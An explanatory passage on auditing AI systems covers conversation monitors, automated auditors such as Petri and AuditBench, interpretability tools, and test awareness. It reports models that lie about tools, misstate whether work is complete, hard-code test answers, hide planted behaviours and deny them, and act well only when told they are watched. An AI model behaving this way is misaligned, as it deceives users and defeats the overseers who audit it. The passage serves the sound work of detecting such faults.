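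People therefore need to read a random selection of the flagged conversations. Reading the unflagged ones is much less productive, since a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have about a 10% chance of finding even one missed fault. Testing the judge on conversations already known to be faulty is a more practical way to measure how much it misses. A second judge can also help. If it made errors as often as the first but independently, using it to check the 1,089 flagged conversations would leave 81 real faults and about 10 false alarms. However, two copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

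Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and attempts by human testers to provoke bad behaviour. The judges scored each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared their scores with human experts' labels. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older reasoning model o3, and o3 did better than o1, both at estimating severity and at finding real problems without raising false alarms. The ranking is useful for choosing a judge, but Sheahan deliberately made bad behaviour more common in the test than it is in live use, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice.

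Agreement figures can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A classifier that always answered "mild" would also be within one level on everything except the severe cases. They first used a cheaper model to screen out irrelevant conversations. It kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe problems, and the rest never reached the main classifier.

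Privacy makes human checking harder. In the guidance study, Anthropic's staff could check the automatic grader by hand only on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. The grader may be more or less accurate on conversations with users who never press it.

### Grouping conversations that nobody may read

Even accurate judgements leave an auditor with thousands of separate complaints. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in Claude conversations without having people read them. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. The system converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these lists to group similar answers into clusters. A language model then writes a title and summary for each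 cluster. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information.

Clio identified the right category for 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that it can sort conversations by ordinary subject, which is easier than recognising faults. It costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

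Anthropic used the clusters to check its own safety filters. For each cluster, it compared how often the filters flagged conversations with how worrying a language model judged them to be. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to errors. The filters wrongly flagged conversations in which people wanted help with their CVs or discussed combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An auditor could compare any two monitors this way without knowing beforehand where either one fails.

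Clustering shows only patterns relevant to the question the analysis starts with, so asking what users wanted reveals little about what the model did wrong. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead asked which values Claude expressed. From 700,000 conversations in one week, they kept 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts, and found 3,307 values. The most common values were unsurprising, with "helpfulness" in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%. Rare values were more useful to an auditor, because a few undesirable ones led Anthropic to likely jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

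In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic merged the list into 339 broader values and compared three Claude models in 20 languages, using 309,815 conversations. The sample has roughly equal numbers of conversations for each model and language, which makes comparisons easier but means it doesn't represent overall use. The Decoder reports that the study's four summary scales explain only about 15% of the variation left after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's own values. A Claude model assigned the labels, so any blind spot it shares with the models under study would go unnoticed.

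Clio protects privacy through layers of safeguards that Anthropic has tested but that offer no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from summaries like Clio's. *Urania* (2025) introduced a similar tool with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests that people made to the image generator Nano Banana. Because differential privacy prevents any single conversation from noticeably changing the result, an audit that relies on it can't reveal a fault that occurs in only one conversation. Clio's minimum cluster size has a similar effect, and Anthropic switches it off for safety investigations, which only a few authorised staff can see.

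Averages over a large sample can hide a fault too. The guidance study started from a random sample of one million conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of those where people asked for personal advice. The rate was 25% when the advice was about relationships and 38% when it was about spirituality.

### Following a fault from one version to the next

Once people have confirmed a pattern, the auditor writes fixed instructions for judging it and applies them to every later version of the system. If the judge and the system changed at the same time, the results could not be compared.

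Users change as well. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful patterns became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but people may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a different group may have started leaving feedback. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

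Replaying old conversations avoids much of this problem. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a replacement, so that both models faced the same users and requests. They used this to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and later checked the forecasts against real use. The table gives five of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

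| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools but missed the rise in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers attributed this error mainly to differences between the replay and the live system. Across all 20 behaviours, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change, but they were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also varied from week to week within a single version, often by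 more than the difference between versions, so comparing one week before a release with one week after it could easily mislead.

Replay can reveal new faults as well as measure known ones. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is their only example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

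Outsiders can try the same method on WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting fault rates were, on average, within roughly a factor of three of the rates in real use. The estimates were much less accurate for faults linked to long tasks with tools, which are scarce in chats from 2023 and 2024.

Outside researchers still rarely get access to current data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, choose their own questions and run privacy-preserving analyses of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic excluded all business customers from the data. It chose METR's sample of coding sessions to span a model release so the team could compare use before and after the release.

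## Probing the system with controlled tests and automated auditors

Records of live use show what a system did, but rarely what caused it. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back, but those users may also have asked about different things. To find out whether the pushback itself caused the increase, an auditor would have to give Claude the same conversations with and without the pushback.

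### Changing one feature at a time

A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs that differ in only one feature. The auditor runs many such pairs through the system and measures how much the result changes. For a loan classifier, a pair could be the same application with two different ages. For a recommender, it could be the same viewing history with and without one film.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot judges plans more kindly when the user wrote them. The auditor collects 200 business plans and submits each one twice, in separate conversations, once as "my plan" and once as "my colleague's plan". The (invented) results look like this:

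| | Approves "my colleague's plan" | Rejects "my colleague's plan" |
|---|---|---|
| Approves "my plan" | 90 | 32 |
| Rejects "my plan" | 8 | 70 |

The chatbot approved 122 plans (61%) when they were presented as the user's own and 98 (49%) when they were presented as a colleague's, a difference of 12 percentage points. The verdict was the same in 160 pairs, so the evidence comes from the other 40. In 32 of those, the chatbot approved only the version presented as the user's. If authorship made no difference, the 40 pairs should split roughly in half, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 5,500 audits.

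If *b* of *n* pairs changed in one direction and *c* in the other, the shift is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. In this example, the 95% interval is about 6 to 18 points. If the auditor had used 200 plans for one wording and 200 different plans for the other, the same approval rates would have given an interval of about 2 to 22 points, because some of the shift could come from differences between the two sets of plans.

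Language models often answer the same question differently on a second try, so the auditor should also submit some plans twice with identical wording. Random changes of verdict go both ways about equally, so they don't shift the average. The repeats also help the auditor detect a feature that helps some plans and hurts others. Such a feature can leave the average unchanged, but it will change more verdicts than identical repeats do.

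Changing one feature often changes others too. "My colleague's plan" is longer than "my plan" and implies a workplace. A name that suggests a different ethnic group may also suggest a different age or social class. The auditor can use many wordings so that no single side effect appears in every pair. The auditor can also add a version that has the side effect without the feature. If approval stays high for "the plan I wrote at work", the mention of work isn't the cause of lower approval for "my colleague's plan".

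Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used strict pairs of this kind to train models for testing. In one system prompt, they told the model that people audited all its interactions before delivery, and in the other, that its interactions reached the user unfiltered. The prompts were otherwise identical, and the researchers used eight phrasings of each clause.

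A system can also pick up a feature indirectly. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied had no race input, so editing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. Yet the algorithm gave the same score to Black and white patients who were not equally ill. A null result from counterfactual pairs therefore doesn't show that a system treats two groups alike.

Auditors usually test many features, which creates false alarms. With 50 features that have no effect and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.1% here. The chatbot result would pass easily. When missing a real effect would be a serious mistake, the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may suit better, since it limits the expected share of false findings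 among those reported. With either method, results that remain significant are worth retesting on new cases.

The same design works on a reward model's scores, and an auditor can also use it to look for changes that should matter but don't. Every version, though, requires someone to think of a feature before testing it.

### Letting one model question another

An *automated auditor* is a language model that plans and holds conversations with the system under test (the *target*) and records them for another model or a person to judge. It can try far more situations than a human tester, including ones its users did not write out in full.

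Anthropic released Petri, one of the best-known automated auditors, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes *seed instructions*, which are short, plain-language descriptions of what to investigate. Anthropic explained at the launch that an auditor model plans how to investigate each seed and then talks to the model being tested. A judge model then scores the transcripts so that people can find the ones worth reading.

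Petri is now in its third version, and Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company controls it. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions for the judge. One seed, a single paragraph, concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. From it, the auditor invents the user, writes the target's system prompt and carries on a conversation of up to 30 turns. If one approach doesn't elicit sycophancy, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. The judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on each dimension, with a written justification that cites particular messages.

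Petri's companion, Bloom, examines a single behaviour in more depth than Petri, which covers many, and now runs on top of it. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the researcher supplies only a description of the behaviour, such as "the model validates a user's fantastical beliefs". One model analyses the description and writes scenarios and a scoring guide. Petri's auditor then runs the scenarios, and its judge scores the conversations. Anthropic summarised the results of the original Bloom as an *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations in which the behaviour scored at least 7 out of 10.

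Bloom writes scenarios to bring out a behaviour, so an elicitation rate of 20% doesn't mean that users see it in a fifth of their conversations. The rate also depends on the description and settings, so Meridian Labs asks researchers to publish the full configuration with any result. With the configuration fixed, the rate is a reasonable way to compare two models or two versions of one model. Petri's rollbacks likewise make it better at finding a target's worst behaviour than at estimating its usual behaviour.

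### AuditBench: 56 models with something to find

Researchers need models with known faults to measure how much an automated auditor misses. Marks and colleagues had only one such model, and no team could audit it again after learning its fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts each audit afresh.

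Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen the model behave that way, so these models learned the behaviour only from descriptions.

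Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions, had a language model rewrite the answers to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models they used KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions. They made 56 models in total, combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of suppressing confession. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the training against confession, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and models trained on documents on about 51%. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

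The investigating agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk with the target and set its system prompt. The researchers compared 13 tool sets, one with only these abilities and 12 with an extra tool. They ran each set 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits. At the end of each audit, the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

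Three of the tools change how the target produces text. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues. With *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside any chat. The researchers tested each tool in a plain form and in a *scaffolded* form, in which another model writes varied prompts, runs them and returns the results.

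| Tool added to conversation | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools in plain form | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain tools gave the agent nothing beyond what conversation had, while the scaffolded versions raised success by 16 to 22 points, so much of the benefit came from the variety of prompts. The benefit also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in over 80% of audits of the models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles how they learned the behaviour. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine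 of the 12 tools did worse.

These success rates are generous in that an agent counts as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Every target also had something planted in it, so the figures don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of the same tools.

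#### Why behaviour that depends on context escapes

In ordinary conversation, the agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding. It rarely identified the model that praised Anthropic's staff, because that model behaved normally with everyone else and the agent had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee.

User sampling got round this by having the target supply the context by writing the user's side of the conversation. The target produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, since such users had featured in its training. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and saw that the target treated them differently. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the conversation-trained version (both without KTO). This method depends on training having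 made the target likely to produce the trigger when it writes as a user, which may not hold for a trigger that nobody deliberately put in the data.

#### Why good evidence often goes to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output alone contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on that check often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

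Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's response with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. Targets that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those audits its questions were about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. As a result, it recognised the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. That test used Petri's first version, whose standard seeds mostly concerned sabotage, so it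 is weak evidence of how the current version would perform.

The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Petri's summaries described one model's enthusiasm growing as the conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. One tool's output pointed to competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Coming up with a hypothesis is much harder than checking whether evidence fits one. An auditor choosing tools should therefore ask how often people or agents reach the right conclusion with them, and not just how informative the output looks to someone who knows the answer.

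### Reading and altering the model itself

Some methods go beyond conversation and use a model's internal numbers, its raw output scores or the effects of training it further. Most were tested on planted behaviours. They differ considerably in what access they need and how much the auditor must already suspect.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks a model's activations into a limited set of features that a person can name, such as "regulatory frameworks". In AuditBench, the researchers ran 50 general prompts through each target and gave the agent the most active features. This helped little on average, but on one model that argues against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1, because the features helped it identify the subject. The method requires access to the target's activations and an autoencoder already trained for that kind of model.

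**Activation oracles.** Instead of a list of features, the agent can use an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle raised success on the same anti-regulation model to 14 of 16 audits, but scaffolded prefilling and text completion, which need no internal access, reached 15. Some of the oracle's answers were too general to act on. Like the feature list, an oracle requires access to activations, and someone also has to train it. Across the five internal tools in AuditBench, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets and fell by 3 to 4 points on those trained with KTO.

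**Diff Mining.** If the auditor also has the model from which developers made the target, they can compare the two. At each point in a text, a language model gives every *token* in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a raw score called a *logit*. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_tuned(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

for each token *v* after each piece of text *x*. They record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and then count which ones recur. About 1,000 ordinary web texts, with 30 positions in each, are enough.

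Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining on an open copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One pass turned up tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" ranked high, and one of the model's beliefs was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it is out of place. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, whereas an auditor would see only the word "chocolate" and have to work out what it meant. The choice of text also matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers came up only with Spanish or multilingual text. Diff Mining needs no activations, but it needs logits from both models, which commercial services rarely provide in full.

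**Limited-parameter fine-tuning.** Kane and colleagues test a suspicion by training the model towards it. They fine-tune the target on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction of the weights, typically between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour hidden somewhere should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. They measure this as

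R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training)

and compare the result with a control, which is either a similar model or an unrelated behaviour. If they update every weight, both models learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

In the main test, five small models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attempts to draw out the behaviour failed to distinguish these models from sound ones, but limited training succeeded. Limited training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using examples on a related subject rather than the planted behaviour. That comparison is less well controlled because the original model had not received any of the extra training.

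Kane and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights allowed to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two. The method requires permission to fine-tune the model and examples of the relevant kind of fault. It doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, and nobody has yet measured its false alarm rate.

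**Reference feature atlases.** Normally an auditor builds and labels a new set of features for each model. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one shared set on four models and reuse it. They fit a linear map from the shared features to the new model's activations, subtract the map's predictions, and look for features in the remainder.

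The researchers planted three odd objectives in two models, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked it 12th on one of the two models. Suppressing the leading features also stopped the behaviour. However, the ranking compared transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that didn't, so the researchers already had examples of what they were looking for. This is better evidence that an atlas can locate the cause of a known fault than that it can discover an unknown one. An atlas also needs activations from the target and from every model in the panel, and a habit that the whole panel shares will look normal.

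An auditor who can see only outputs can also score them with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a chatbot a secret instruction to want to harm the user but act helpfully, then removed every answer that looked at all suspicious. Amram measured how much more likely a base model found each remaining answer after an introduction describing an assistant that secretly wants to cause harm than after one describing an ordinary assistant. This difference in log-probability, summed over 30 answers, ranked the secretly harmful chatbot above the ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, asked directly which chatbot had written each answer, scored 48%. The auditor must still suspect the right intention and describe it, and Amram tested small models whose secret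 intention came from a prompt rather than from training.

### Asking the model

An auditor can also ask the target directly whether it has hidden goals or habits. This takes almost no effort, and the AuditBench models trained on documents confessed about half the time before further training stopped them. A confession gives the auditor something to check, but a denial is much weaker evidence, since a model may have learned to conceal a habit or may be unable to detect it.

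Some researchers have tried to make the answers more reliable through training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. None of the examples mentioned hidden goals. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights at much greater cost, and told it to keep that objective secret.

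They measured detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that were true) with recall (the share of secret objectives admitted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original model denied everything and scored 0. After the training, the average score was 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The wording of questions also matters, since the model was less forthcoming when asked whether its behaviour could cause harm.

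Li and colleagues wrote the secret objective into the system prompt, where the model could read it. A habit learned in training doesn't appear in the conversation, and a model may follow it without being able to describe it. The experiment shows that training can make a model more willing to report what it has been told, which is useful when a customer or attacker slips it secret instructions. Li and colleagues did not test whether the same training helps a model report its own learned habits. The training also changes the model, so the auditor should confirm any admission in the deployed version.

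### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Most of the evidence for these tools comes from behaviours that researchers planted, which may make the tools look better than they are. Training on one narrow subject leaves strong traces. For example, a model just trained on thousands of documents about cake baking may overuse the word "cake" in unrelated text, which a method like Diff Mining detects. Developers of deployed systems train on a broad mixture of data, and a fault may emerge from it without any single set of examples causing it.

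Kocher and colleagues partly answered this by diluting the planted material with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining still found more relevant words than an older method based on activations, and an agent did better using it. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were specifically trained not to disclose theirs, while most natural faults aren't concealed in this way. GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, was obvious to users within days. AuditBench may therefore underestimate how well an audit would catch a fault like that, and overestimate how well it would catch a subtle habit that emerged from a long and varied training run.

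The average success rate in AuditBench was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours. So no single figure from such a benchmark can be used as the chance that an audit will find a natural fault. Planted behaviours are useful for comparing tools and identifying those that don't work, and a tool that succeeds across several kinds of training deserves more trust than one that succeeds on a single kind. Kane and colleagues' work on Qwen is closer to a test on natural faults, but they chose a fault that other researchers had already found.

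### When the model knows it is a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat this *test awareness* as a serious limit on their own results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of evaluation and grading, which it didn't always put into words. Counting how often a model mentions being tested therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test.

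Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and saw little misbehaviour. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that because the model so often recognised the tests, the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A few days after the launch, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

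A clean audit result can be much weaker evidence if faulty models recognise the test. Suppose 10% of models have a certain fault, and an audit exposes it 80% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test and never if it does. If no model recognises the test, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If faulty models recognise it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

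The objection that models can recognise tests applies mainly to results that show no misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a test it recognises, the auditor has still learned something, unless the model was playing along with what it took for fiction. Comparisons between versions are less reliable than they seem, since a drop in misbehaviour could mean that the model improved or only that it got better at spotting tests. Reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues tested for directly, can also make a model look better in tests than in use.

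Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic, and the current version can filter out auditor messages that seem artificial. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in actual use. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, also helps because real people wrote the requests. None of these measures proves that a model failed to notice the test, because a model that mentions testing less often may still notice it just as often.

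Auditors can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves during the test. Kane and colleagues had in effect planted test awareness in their five small models, which behaved well whenever the prompt implied that somebody was checking. Questioning did not expose the models, but how quickly they learned the bad behaviour did. Those models were far smaller and simpler than GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model that learned by itself to tell a test from real use.

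## Finding what the system has learned to ignore

When a system ignores something, its output usually looks ordinary. A classifier that misses a tumour outputs "no tumour", as it would for a healthy patient, so the auditor has no strange behaviour to investigate. A system can ignore something for four reasons. The information may never reach it. It may have learned to use a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it, instead of the relevant information. The affected group may be too small to change the average performance that training improves. Or nobody may check the cases the system dismisses, so no label records the mistake.

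Each cause needs its own test. Tracing the inputs comes first because it takes little work and a missing input can be mistaken for any of the other causes.

### Inputs that never arrive

Several programs usually select, convert and shorten data before a model receives it, and any of them can lose information. If a hospital renames a laboratory test, the software may stop recognising it and fill in an average value. If a contract is too long for a language model, the software around the model may cut off the last pages. Shrinking an image also loses detail. When software reduces an X-ray 40 cm wide to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers nearly 2 mm, so a 4 mm spot on the lung is about two pixels wide.

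To trace the inputs, the auditor compares the original records from a few dozen real cases with the exact numbers or text the model received. For long inputs, the auditor can plant a marker, such as an invented code word on the last page of a contract, and search for it in the logged input. The auditor also counts how often each field is blank or holds a default value, separately for each site and month, because a field that is blank in 3% of all records may be blank in every record from one clinic.

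Timestamps in stored records can hide that an input was missing when the model made its prediction. A record may list a blood test under the hour when the nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory sent the result four hours later. Testing the model on these records would then give it a value that it doesn't have in live use. The auditor should rebuild each input using only the data that had arrived by the time of the prediction.

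### Shortcuts that make the real evidence unnecessary

A system may receive the right information without needing to use it. Suppose a classifier learns to detect pneumonia from equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, compared with 1% at the second. A classifier that recognised the hospital and ignored the lungs would give every image from the first hospital a higher pneumonia score.

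A common measure for such classifiers is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier in this invented example would have an AUC of 0.78 on the combined images but 0.5 within either hospital, so calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would reveal the problem.

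Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, looked for this problem by training and testing neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai hospital in New York and Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system, and even its department, with extremely high accuracy, and they adjusted their predictions accordingly. Different patients or equipment could explain part of the drop in performance, so the comparison doesn't show how much came from this shortcut.

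Comparing hospitals also misses shortcuts that work inside a single one. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) examined one possible shortcut, the direction from which the X-ray is taken. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, so the view can be a clue to how sick someone is. The researchers trained a classifier to make predictions that did not depend on the view, and it did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary classifier. This is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause and performance improved.

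An auditor who can't retrain the system can still use counterfactual pairs, this time looking for an output that should change and doesn't. If cutting the income on a loan application from £40,000 to £4,000 doesn't change the score, the classifier isn't using income for that applicant. The auditor then removes the suspected shortcut, keeps the real evidence and checks whether the output changes.

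### Why heat maps can mislead

Auditors of image classifiers often use a *heat map*, which colours the pixels that most influenced the output. Some methods measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and others measure how much it changes when they cover one region at a time.

A saliency map shows which pixels influenced a classifier's output, but not which pattern in those pixels mattered. If the map of a chest X-ray is bright over the hospital's label in the corner, the classifier may be relying on the label, and this is worth investigating. Brightness over the lungs is much weaker evidence that the classifier relies on signs of disease. A classifier that relied on the contrast typical of one hospital's machine could produce the same map, because that contrast affects the lungs too.

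Heat maps can also miss a feature when another one leads to the same answer. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia if it detects either a shadow on the lung or a label from the intensive-care unit. On an image with both, covering just one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so the map would show neither as important. Changing one input at a time has the same weakness, so the auditor should test the image with both features, with each one alone and with neither. The image with only the label would expose the shortcut, because the classifier would report pneumonia in a clear lung.

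### UNMASK: finding shortcuts in text and testing them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for shortcuts worth testing in text classifiers. In its main test, a classifier read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A classifier trained on this data may or may not rely on that pattern.

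UNMASK works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs every pattern on the labelled examples and keeps those linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It finds examples where the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier still predicts that label too often.
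4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and a different model checks the result.

The program then computes

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

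UNMASK selected ten patterns and confirmed that BERT, an older language model trained for this task, relied on nine of them and the related model RoBERTa on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 affected neither model. So even a strong correlation in the training data is only a reason to test whether a model relies on it.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews, where words such as "great" predict a positive label because they express the reviewer's opinion. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test there. This is reassuring, but the control used only one model and one training run.

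The rewriting step is less reliable. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct in 94. If the other six edits changed the right answer, even a perfect classifier could show an average fall of up to 6 points, twice the minimum for calling something a shortcut, so small effects are somewhat doubtful. The program also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the measured shift may exaggerate the influence of any one of them. Because every pattern has to be a line of code, UNMASK can't find shortcuts based on topic or style.

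### Groups too rare to move the average

A system can fail a small group badly without much effect on its overall figures. Suppose 1% of patients have an unusual form of a disease, and a classifier gets 40% of them wrong but only 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 5.35%. Classifying all the unusual cases correctly would lower that rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so training that minimises the average error gains little from correcting them.

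If the records identify the groups, the auditor can calculate an error rate for each. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a BERT classifier in the ordinary way to detect toxic comments, and it was right 92.6% of the time overall. They divided the comments into 16 groups according to which of eight demographic identities a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. In the worst group, accuracy was 59.0%.

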